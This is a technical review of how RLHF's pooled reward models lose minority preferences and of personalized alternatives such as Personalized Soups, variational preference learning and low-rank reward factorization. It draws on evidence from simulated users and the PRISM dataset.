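# Personalized and Multi-Objective Reward Models as an Alternative to Majority Aggregation of Human Feedback

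## How pooling human feedback loses minority preferences

Personalized and multi-objective reward models let developers train a language model on human feedback without first merging everyone's judgments into one score. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In RLHF, paid raters choose the better of two responses. Raters often disagree, and the usual method treats their disagreement as random error around a shared standard. Some of it is error, but much of it arises because people want different things. When they do, training tends to produce the assistant the larger group wants, and the smaller group gets the same assistant.

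### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a rater picks one, and the developers collect many thousands of these choices. They use the choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. They then train the first model, now called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage, so the policy cannot respond to differences between people that the reward model does not capture.

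A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the choices to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't take into account who is choosing. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers who fit one such model to everybody's choices (a pooled reward model) treat raters as interchangeable.

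Suppose 100 people compare a short and a long answer to the same question, and 70 pick the short one. The best-fitting scores make the formula return 0.7, which puts the short answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap may not reflect any individual's preference. It is the same whether 70 people firmly want short answers and 30 just as firmly want long ones, or all 100 lean slightly toward short answers and choose inconsistently. In both cases, a policy that picks the higher-scoring answer gives all 100 people short answers. A thinner majority has the same effect, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a split of 51 to 49.

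In practice, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts away from the starting model, and the strength of that penalty, β, determines how often the policy still gives the minority's answer. The trained policy's odds of writing the short answer equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(0.85/β). If the starting model was evenly split and β is 1, the policy writes short answers 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to nearly 5,000 to 1. If the starting model already favored short answers 80 to 20, the policy favors them by near 90 to 10 even at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. In their test of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the starting version tended to put almost all the probability on one response of a pair, possibly just because the two differed in length.

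Their remedy is a different penalty, which should make the policy's proportions match those of the reward model. In experiments on two small models, it cut their measure of mismatch by 29% and 41%. The 30 people who want long answers gain only modestly, because a proportional policy still does not adapt to who is asking. It gives everyone a short answer 70% of the time, at random, and so pleases the user in 58 requests out of 100 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 if it always answered briefly.

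Raters often disagree about how long a response should be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only merged labels. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Verbosity played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and mistakes in the responses in only 14% and 24%. They did the sorting themselves and agreed with each other only moderately, so these percentages are rough, but mistakes clearly explain the smaller share of disagreements.

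The same researchers then trained reward models on this data. In theory, a split vote should produce a smaller gap between the two answers' reward scores than a unanimous one. In their tests, the gaps on divisive pairs were similar to those on pairs where raters agreed, even when training used every individual label. Developers often discard even more information by taking the majority vote before training, so the data records a 70 to 30 split only as a win for the short answer.

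### Strength of preference and hidden context

A vote also doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. If a response leaves 60 people better off by 1 unit and 40 people worse off by 5 than an alternative would, its average effect is (60 − 200)/100, or −1.4. But if everyone consistently picks whichever response is better for them, the labels favor this one 60 to 40, the pooled reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than the alternative, and the policy learns to write it.

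The assumption that people choose consistently matters here. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose less consistently when little is at stake. The 60 people who gain slightly would then pick the response only 73% of the time and the 40 who lose would almost never pick it, so it would get 44% of the choices and lose. Inconsistency therefore carries some information about the strength of preferences, though developers can hardly count on it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which 90% of people gain half a unit from a response and 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5 units. The average effect is −0.6, but the response still wins about 56% of the choices, even after accounting for inconsistency.

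Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another, and some early teams did, but they discarded some of that information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark the strength of each preference, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) merged the ratings "much better" and "better" before training a model to answer questions using a web browser.

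Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute these failures to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from well-off families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time but greatly disadvantages the students who needed the information to see how they could afford college.

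Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, a pooled reward model with unlimited data and no restriction on its scores ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating another candidate. With two candidates, that is majority vote. With more, it favors responses that few people mind. This can be a virtue, and the researchers also warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But Borda count can also choose the option with the lowest average value. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equal groups judge summaries. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones, so medium narrowly wins. The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. In their analysis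 of 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, changing how often each option was compared could reorder the options in 306.

More data of the same kind does not solve this. If the 40 people in the 60 to 40 example lost a tenth of a unit instead of 5, the average effect would be +0.56, making the response good on average, but every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons, however many, can always rank responses by their average benefit. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to people who don't always give the same answer to the same comparison.

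Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, at least records that a disagreement exists. It gives each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. In the simpler of two versions, the spread is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that A beats B is Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting works as before, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. They tried it on an artificial problem where a hidden coin flip decided the value of some options but not others, and the fitted spreads were wide only for the options that the coin flip affected.

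A developer could use such a spread to find the topics that divide users, or to steer the policy away from responses that score badly at the low end of the spread. For the admissions chatbot, it could reveal that users disagree about grant information, but not that a particular student wants it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) object in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot predict a given user's reward. A wide spread also does not distinguish two groups with settled views from one group that keeps changing its mind, since both count as hidden context.

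### Who supplies the feedback

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker" in early systems, whose developers typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States, with a handful doing most of the rating. It cites WebGPT, for which five contractors provided about half of the data, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, for which roughly 20 crowdworkers provided about 80%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such models were already implicitly personalized to raters unknown to the eventual users. Some developers published almost nothing about who their raters were.

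Even within these small groups, people often disagreed. The WebGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same rate for its roughly 40 contractors, who were hired after being screened for, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Two raters would agree this often if every comparison split the group about 84 to 16. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only 63% of the time.

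The crowdworker complaint is about the sample, so a developer could address it by recruiting a larger and more representative one. (Kirk later led the collection of PRISM, a dataset that links each rating to the person who gave it.) Better recruitment would help the admissions chatbot, whose raters were richer than the students who most needed it. It would not help the 30 people who want long answers, because they were already in the sample in their correct proportion and the majority outvoted them when the ratings were pooled.

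### What a single policy can achieve

Shirali and colleagues divide the population into types, each with its own reward function, and argue that a single policy serving everyone should maximize the average reward across them. Part of their reason is technical. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score of one type would leave its members' choices unchanged. That addition could change which policy is best under a rule such as "maximize the reward of the worst-off type", but not under a weighted average. Equal weight for each person is the obvious default, though they allow that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and that this is more a social question than a technical one.

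Even the best single policy misses some of the benefit that a personalized policy could provide. In the 60 to 40 example, the best single policy would rightly reject the response, making the average effect 0 instead of −1.4. A policy conditioned on the user's group would give the response only to the majority, for an average effect of +0.6. A developer may still want a single policy when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, or when the developer can't tell users apart.

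To find the best single policy, a developer needs to know something about who gave which label. Shirali and colleagues work through two levels:

- **Two labels from the same person.** Knowing only that one rater made both choices lets a developer estimate how much preferences vary, and so partly correct the training objective. The result is closer to the average reward but still an approximation.
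- **A label from every type on every pair.** This is enough to find the best policy exactly, given enough data. But with more than three types, any direct training method that achieves this has to throw away every pair on which the types disagree.

They tried the second level on simulated users programmed to prefer long, short or medium-length text. The reward model then ranked responses in line with the true average 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the pooled model, which is a small gain for such expensive data. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the scores, and using the result to relabel the data. So even a developer who wants one model for everybody may do best to learn personalized rewards first, and could then just as well use them to give different people different answers.

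### Two ways of keeping the disagreement

There are two main ways to do that. In the first, developers choose a few objectives in advance, such as brevity or friendliness, and train a reward model for each. The user then sets a weight for each objective, and the weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … gives the total score. Personalized Soups (Jang et al., 2023) takes this approach. The user can see and change the weights, but the developers chose the objectives, so a user whose preference falls outside them cannot express it through the weights.

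The second way is to infer the reward function from a person's own choices, without a list. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning turns a few of one person's comparisons into a user vector, a short string of numbers that represents their preferences, and feeds it to the reward model along with the response. The only training data it needs beyond what the pooled method uses is a record of which choices came from the same rater. Users don't need to be able to describe what they want, but the system has to infer it correctly from very little evidence, and the numbers in the vector aren't labeled.

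## Methods tested on simulated users: Personalized Soups and variational preference learning

Both approaches were tested mainly on simulated users, which are rules or models that produce preference labels in place of people. Simulation was hard to avoid because few datasets at the time recorded the conflicting preferences of many identifiable people. It also lets the experimenter know what each user wants and check whether the system found it. But the experimenter also decides how much the users differ, which explains a good part of the results.

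### One policy per preference

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) look for a policy that maximizes the user's weighted sum of rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. With fixed weights this is ordinary RLHF, since the sum is a single score. The hard part is serving users with different weights without training a new policy for each.

They chose six preferences, in three opposed pairs:

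- Expertise: an answer that an elementary school student could follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could.
- Informativeness: a concise answer, or one that leaves out no background.
- Style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

Each simulated user takes one side of each pair, which gives eight possible users. To produce labels, Jang and colleagues gave 10,000 prompts to Tulu-30B, an open model, and told it to answer in line with a given preference. GPT-4 then compared two such answers and picked the better one, judging only by that preference. The reward models also learned to score answers that fit the preference above neutral ones, and neutral ones above answers that went against it.

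Next, they trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Tulu-7B, on each preference's reward. To serve a particular user, they merge the relevant copies by averaging their parameters, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here θ₁ is the full list of parameters of the policy trained on r₁, and so on. If a user cares equally about simple, concise and friendly answers, each parameter of the merged model is the average of that parameter's values in the three policies. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger than a single policy.

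The saving grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten two-way dimensions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but a developer who merges policies needs to train only 20. An eleventh dimension would double the combinations but require only two more policies.

The merged policy is not guaranteed to maximize the weighted reward, because a model's behavior is not proportional to its parameters. For example, in a toy network that multiplies its input by a × b, a copy with a = 2 and b = 0.5 and another with a = 0.5 and b = 2 both multiply by 1. Averaging their parameters gives a = b = 1.25, which multiplies by about 1.56. Merging works better in practice than this suggests, probably because the copies start from the same model and training changes them only a little. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had already merged policies trained on different rewards. They aimed for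 Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy could beat on one reward without doing worse on another. Their argument that they reached this goal relies on working hypotheses that their experiments supported, not on a general proof. Jang and colleagues extended the idea to conflicting preferences, but they merged only three policies at a time, so it is unclear how well merging ten would work.

### How the merged policies performed

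Jang and colleagues compared their method with five others on 50 prompts and all eight combinations of preferences. The most important of the five, which they call prompted multi-objective training, uses a single policy that receives the user's three preferences in the prompt and learns from the average of the three rewards. It has to be trained on every combination. For each pair of answers, a judge decided which better fit each of the three preferences, and the answer chosen for more preferences won. The win rates below exclude ties and are averaged over the five other methods.

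| Method | GPT-4 as judge | 24 crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Pooled training (ordinary RLHF) | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Stating the preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4 preferred | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the human judges preferred the prompted multi-objective policy. Head-to-head, Personalized Soups won 174 to 154 when GPT-4 judged and lost 86 to 67 when people did. Both margins are small enough to have arisen by chance, so the test does not establish which method is better, but it does suggest that merging performs nearly as well as training on every combination. The human scores are also weaker evidence about personalization than they appear, because the crowdworkers judged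 how well answers fit assigned preferences rather than their own. The researchers also used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each policy to keep, which may inflate the scores of the methods that train policies this way.

When GPT-4 judged which answer was better in general, the pooled policy won. Personalized Soups did about as well as the starting model, so the personalized policies did not gain the general improvement that ordinary training brings.

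A final experiment added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the style options, for 16 combinations. Personalized Soups needed only two new policies, while the prompted policy had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 judging, Personalized Soups won 59.1% of their comparisons, excluding ties. None of the preferences concerned accuracy, and some of the published samples are inaccurate. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the sassy version for children said it is neither, and a longer version made up a story about Greeks and Romans sending love letters in bananas.

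### Inferring a user vector from a few choices

For variational preference learning, Poddar and colleagues train two networks together. The first, the encoder, takes a handful of response pairs and one person's choice in each pair. A language model has already turned each response, with its prompt, into a list of numbers. The encoder combines these lists and outputs a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, for each number in the user vector z. A wide spread means the choices so far leave that part of the user's taste uncertain.

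The second network, the reward model, scores a response s given a vector z drawn from those curves. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to one user at a time, with r(A, z) and r(B, z) in place of r(A) and r(B).

Training maximizes an objective with two terms:

average of log P(the user's choice | z) − β × KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is a standard distribution shared by everyone (the prior), and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. If p is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and q is a bell curve over a single number with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An encoder that outputs exactly the prior has zero divergence but conveys nothing about the user. Placing the user at μ = 2 with σ = 0.5 gives a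 divergence of about 2.3, so at β = 1 it improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than 2.3.

This penalty stops the encoder from mapping users to isolated points, which would leave new users in gaps that the reward model was not trained on. It also lets developers draw random vectors from p and train one policy to behave well for all of them. After deployment, a new user answers a few questions, the encoder turns the answers into a vector, and the policy adapts to it without retraining.

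If the penalty is too strong, though, the encoder can end up outputting the prior for every user, a failure known as posterior collapse, and the method becomes a pooled reward model again. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, saw this happen in simulated robot tasks with long sequences of actions. They also object that the encoder needs a fixed number of answers from each user, although Poddar and colleagues supplied between two and eight in one of their language tests.

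The rewards for different users also need a common scale. If a simulated user always chooses consistently, larger gaps between scores fit the data better, so the size of the gaps is arbitrary. One user's rewards might run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, and a policy trained on both would mostly favor the first user. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw score with the average probability that the response beats others sampled from the data, according to that user's reward model. This average, which always lies between 0 and 1, is the Borda count that pooled training implicitly maximizes across people who disagree, but here it is computed within one user's preferences.

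The system can also use the spread of the user vector to decide what to ask. A question that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about the user. Poddar and colleagues sample sets of candidate questions, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, and choose the set whose answers would reduce this spread most. In their robot tasks, the system performed as well with questions chosen this way as with twice as many random ones.

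### Robots, pets and UltraFeedback

The robot tasks, all simulated, included moving through a maze to the user's favorite spot, placing a box in one of two positions, and putting a bowl in the room the user prefers. The pooled reward model averaged the conflicting goals or followed the majority. In the maze, the policy trained on it headed for a wrong location, while the personalized policy reached the right one nearly as often as a policy given the goal from the start. In a test with 100 simulated users who each ranked five places for the bowl, the personalized method also clearly beat the pooled model. It needed more answers to do well in a tidying task, where users sort kitchen objects by either material or function, because many objects belong in the same place either way.

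In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a policy to write personalized text. Their simplest dataset has two simulated users who both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. The pooled model picked the right description 95% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time when the comparison was between cats and dogs. The personalized model scored 100% on both measures.

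A harder test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chose the response with the higher score on one of these qualities. With two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, the personalized model was right 74.8% of the time and the pooled model 49.8%. With four users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. These results come from GPT-2, a small, older model, but Llama-2-7B gave a similar gap for two users, 76.4% against 47.2%. Distributional preference learning, which represents disagreement but not individual users, did no better than pooling.

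The pooled model scores 50% because of how the researchers built the test. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either was undecided, which left about 4,000 pairs per user out of an original 64,000. The users give opposite answers on each remaining pair, so any model that ignores the user must be right for one and wrong for the other. Every question put to a user also separated the two types. If people disagreed on one pair in ten, and the methods did equally well on the rest, the same 25-point gain would raise overall accuracy by only 2.5 points.

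In the four-user test, the researchers dropped only the pairs on which all four users agreed and those on which the user in question was undecided. Two particular users could still agree on some of the remaining pairs, which then didn't help distinguish them. This probably explains part of the fall to 61.5%. When the researchers trained on a single user who cares about honesty, the personalized and pooled models both reached 77%. This suggests that the 75% with two users was close to the best achievable and that four users were much harder to tell apart.

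Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the users' answers at random to imitate careless answering. The personalized model still outperformed the pooled model with a quarter of the answers flipped, and longer sets of questions made it more robust. With half flipped, the answers carry no information, and the personalized model performed like the pooled one.

According to the appendix, β was set to 0 in the UltraFeedback tests, which removes the second term of the objective, the variational penalty. The best-known language results therefore show that an encoder can recognize a user type from a few answers, but they give no evidence that the penalty helps.

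### A few shared rewards, weighted for each user

In 2025, three groups of researchers proposed a form that combines the two approaches. A user's reward is a personal weighting of a few reward functions that everyone shares:

r_user(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ₁ to φ_K are the shared functions. The formula is the weighted sum from Personalized Soups, but the system learns both the functions and the weights from people's choices, as variational preference learning does with its user vector. Three 2025 papers each present a version: *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues), and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues).

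The idea comes from recommender systems. A table of scores with 1,000 users as rows and 10,000 responses as columns holds 10 million numbers. If each user's scores are a weighted sum of the same six functions, the whole table can be computed from six weights per user and six scores per response, or 66,000 numbers. Such a table is called low-rank. Language models can write endlessly many responses, so a network computes the six scores from the text instead of storing them for each response. In LoRe, this network can be a single new layer on top of an existing reward model.

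Once the functions are learned, a new user needs only a few weights, which can be found by logistic regression without getting stuck in misleading local solutions. Learning the functions is less stable because the weights and functions are multiplied together. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a mathematical decomposition of the table of recorded choices and penalize large weights. They also choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights, and in their simulations 15 such questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than about six functions helped little. Their method needs several people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer, so they used language models to simulate many of the users.

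Both groups compared their method with variational preference learning on simulated users. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, each of 84 users had two traits, such as a taste for long or formal answers. After five answers from a new user, their method scored 77% and variational preference learning 78%. After 20 answers, their method scored 85% and variational preference learning 80%. Bose and colleagues simulated 2,000 users and used nine choices from each new user. Where users differed most, LoRe predicted new users' choices 93.3% of the time, against 86.5% for variational preference learning and 86.4% for the pooled model. But LoRe could be expected to do well in this test, because the simulated users were built as weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

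A developer could turn these rewards into text by training one policy per shared function and merging the policies according to the user's weights, as in Personalized Soups. Bose and colleagues propose this kind of combination. Shenfeld and colleagues instead steer the model while it writes, without changing its parameters. Either way, users no longer have to name their preferences, but they lose the labeled controls. The learned functions may not match any familiar quality, because many different sets of functions can produce the same rewards if the weights are adjusted accordingly. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe their learned functions from examples and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which were close to the traits they had built into the simulation.

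Later work changes parts of this design:

- LoRe does not allow negative weights, so a taste for brevity and a taste for length need separate functions. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, drops the restriction, so that one user can dislike what another likes.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) brings back the bell curves of variational preference learning, this time over the weights. A single best estimate looks equally firm after two answers and after fifty.
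- Kalra and colleagues learn shared directions of preference from choices without names attached, by looking for the main ways in which chosen responses differ from rejected ones. A new user's own answers then supply the weights.

### How diverse the users must be

How well the shared functions can be learned depends on how much users' preferences vary. Suppose there are two functions, one for brevity and one for humor, and every user in the training data cares equally about both. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two scores. Adding one user who cares only about brevity would begin to separate the scores, while adding a thousand more who care equally about both would not.

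*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a formal version of this. Its measure is regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top choice is not the best response for that user. The theorem's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in which a change to the shared functions could alter someone's best response. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If it fails, then for any learner in a broad class there are cases where total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. With data collected in advance, the condition also means that cutting expected regret tenfold takes only a fixed number of extra examples. Weights that together span all K directions satisfy the condition, but they don't need to cover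 directions that cannot change anyone's best response. Barreto and colleagues had earlier derived guarantees on how the error shrinks as the numbers of raters and examples grow, and Kang adds that the kind of rater matters too.

The theorem assumes that the low-rank form is correct, the set of users is fixed, and each user's best response is better than the second-best by a clear margin. Kang's simulations, with 10 users and 10 shared functions, show regret leveling off as predicted, but they include only cases where the users are diverse enough.

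Diverse users may not be enough if training makes the functions too similar. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related design in which the weights also depend on the prompt. By default, the design's components behaved much alike. When the researchers added penalties that pushed the components apart, 50 examples of a new preference improved accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties.

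## What real people's ratings show

Researchers need ratings linked to individual raters to measure how much real people differ and to test whether a reward model can learn those differences. Much of the evidence comes from the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) released with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

### What PRISM recorded

In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including US and UK samples that roughly match the census. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. The dataset links these answers to every rating the person gave.

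Each PRISM participant was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening message in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see, and then continued with the model they had rated highest. The resulting dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Because the instructions steered people toward values and controversy, PRISM probably contains more disagreement than everyday use does.

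Background had some effect on what people talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. But only 11% of the links between identity and topic that Kirk and colleagues tested were statistically significant, and people with little in common often asked nearly the same thing. For example, one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Even when participants asked the same question, they differed in which replies they liked.

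The ranking of the models depended on the subject and the raters. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 participants produced unstable rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated one group picking a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the US sample, took each group's highest-rated model, and measured how well it suited the population. Larger groups generally chose better, and groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to be an exception. Their choices suited the population better on average than those of representative groups, but suited non-white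 people worse. White people are the majority in the sample, so an all-white group probably measures the majority's preferences with less noise, which can raise the average even when the choice is worse for the minority.

### What the 45% result means

No model was most people's favorite. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared among the opening replies, it had a 45% chance of being the participant's top choice. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four replies, but still less than half. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy everyone.

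That is a reasonable conclusion about the 21 models, but it doesn't show how much a personalized model would gain. Even if everyone had identical tastes and chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to four options, a model that scored 0.9 above three equal rivals would win e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 3) of the time, which is also 45%. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model could lose because it handled one subject badly or gave one poor reply. And none of the 21 models had been trained on these participants' ratings, so a single model trained on all those ratings might have pleased more people.

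Researchers would need people to judge the same pair of replies twice, or several people to judge the same pair, to separate taste from chance. PRISM contains neither kind of repeated judgment, and it has little data on each person. The median participant had six conversations, which yield 19 comparisons. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, and the models they rated date from 2023.

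### Room for personalization

How much a personalized reward model can gain depends on how well a pooled model already predicts people's choices and how consistently people choose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the gap between the two the "room for personalization" in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. If a pooled model predicts someone's choices 70% of the time, and that person would repeat a choice 80% of the time, the room is 10 percentage points.

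One study compared eight methods on three datasets, only one of which has human raters. The Personalized Soups dataset uses simulated users designed to hold opposite preferences, and PersonalLLM uses eight existing reward models in place of users. The third dataset, of Reddit summaries, uses ratings from the five people who labeled the most pairs.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs where anyone disagrees | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority | How often the majority vote matches a given user |
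|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Gains from personalization were larger where there was more room for improvement. Where users strongly disagreed, methods differed in accuracy by as much as 36%. On the Reddit summaries, all the methods performed about equally well, except for one that did worse, which showed a language model a few of the user's past choices. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent. If they are right, a perfect personalized model could beat a perfect majority vote by only 3 to 9 points for these five raters.

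The 33% in the table belongs to one user in PersonalLLM, for whom the majority vote is worse than a coin toss. This user is a reward model, so the figure is not evidence of how common such people are. It is still a useful test, because a method can score well on average and work badly for the user who most needs it. The pooled model did not work for this user, but a separate reward model trained only on this user's choices did. The method with the best average accuracy, which shares information between users, worked only partly.

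Personalizing a reward model also sometimes made it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on both, trained it further on one user's choices at a time, and retested it on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer good answers to bad ones. Its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalization tax. The large losses came with the simulated users. Scores stayed roughly stable with the Reddit raters, for whom there was also little to gain from personalization. Further training on narrow data can weaken a model's other abilities, so some of the loss may have little to do with personalization. But a developer who trains a reward model on one person's taste can't assume that it will still judge safety well.

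### Predicting individual people

Personalization at first seemed to help more on PRISM. In 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, their low-rank model, correctly predicted participants' choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model and 61.4% for variational preference learning. LoRe was just as accurate for people outside its training data, using about four examples from each person.

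Later tests contradict this. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies. They report, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected those numbers. It is unclear whether the bug also affected LoRe's results on the Reddit summaries, where LoRe led the pooled model by 5.6 points with 100 examples per training user and by 2.8 points with 150.

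*EpiPersona*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), reports a separate comparison on PRISM participants who were left out of training. LoRe predicted their choices 52% to 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The pooled model scored about 57% and variational preference learning 58%. The paper's own method, which matches a person's past choices to a shared set of persona types, scored 58.5% with one base model and 60.2% with another. The margins of error are nearly two points, so only the 60.2% is clearly better than pooling.

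Eldagla and colleagues then measured how much personalization contributes to such a model's accuracy. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then checked whether accuracy dropped when they set all the deviations to zero, which leaves one reward model for everybody. On PRISM, a reward function fitted to a person's own choices predicted that person's choices about as well as one fitted to a randomly chosen stranger's.

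This could mean that the method is too weak to find personal preferences. To test that, the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which suggests that PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a strong and consistent preference, though the method could still miss weaker ones. The researchers also planted the preference directly in the lists of numbers that represent the replies. Those numbers come from a general-purpose reward model, and if they leave out what people disagree about, no set of personal weights can recover it.

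### Giving people a real choice

Another possible explanation is that the replies in PRISM were too similar for personal values to show. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every reply is secular, a user who wants a religious one can't show that preference by choosing among them.

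Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose among replies hand-picked to express different values. In every country, people's choices ranged widely, from religious and traditional to secular, and from a focus on security to self-expression. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same prompts. The English replies nearly all leaned secular and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. A typical set of four sampled replies had a 15% chance of including at least one traditional reply.

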